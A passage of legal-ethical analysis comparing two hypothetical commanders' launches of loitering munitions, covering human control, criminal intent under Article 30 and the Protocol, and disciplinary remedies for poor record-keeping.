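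At the moment of the strike, the chance that something relevant had changed since the drone's pass was about 4% in both cases. But the commanders had accepted very different risks over the full period. The first had accepted a 5% chance of a relevant change and, if no true target was present, a 1.1% risk of a wrong attack. The second had accepted a 70% chance of a relevant change and, under the same condition, a risk of about 45%.

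The first launch was probably under human control, even though a man died. The search would have ended before the commander's information became too old to rely on, and the commander could explain the weapon and the limit. A lawyer might still ask whether a weapon with a working link was available. If another unit had reported the farmer's lorry a week earlier, the investigator would also have to find out why the report never reached the commander's staff.

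The second launch fails the tracking condition because nothing in the settings would have prevented a strike in the fifth hour, after the military vehicles had left and a market had opened. Whether it also fails the tracing condition depends on what the commander understood. A commander who did not realise how much could change in six hours was not in control in the tracing sense, but one who knew the risk and launched anyway was in a position to answer for it and is more to blame.

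A defence lawyer could argue that the six-hour limit made no difference, because the farmer would also have died under a 15-minute limit. That argument matters much less in a review of control than in a trial over his death, because the commander released the munition to search for up to six hours, and its search ended after three minutes only by chance.

Neither commander would be guilty under the strict reading of Article 30, because a 45% risk is far from practical certainty. Under the Protocol, the second commander might be found to have acted wilfully, but only if a prosecutor could prove that he foresaw and accepted the risk. His one-word form would make that harder to prove, because nothing on it shows that he thought about civilians. The first commander's careful record proves that he foresaw a risk, though a small one that he could justify.

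If only criminal courts reviewed launches, commanders would have a reason to write down as little as possible. Armies can correct this by making it a disciplinary offence to leave out the reasons, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Geneva Conventions already oblige states to suppress violations that are not war crimes, and Bo and colleagues count disciplinary proceedings among the ways to do so. An administrative inquiry could also look beyond the commander. If the unit's form filled in the battery life automatically, every launch that used the form had the same fault, including those that harmed nobody.
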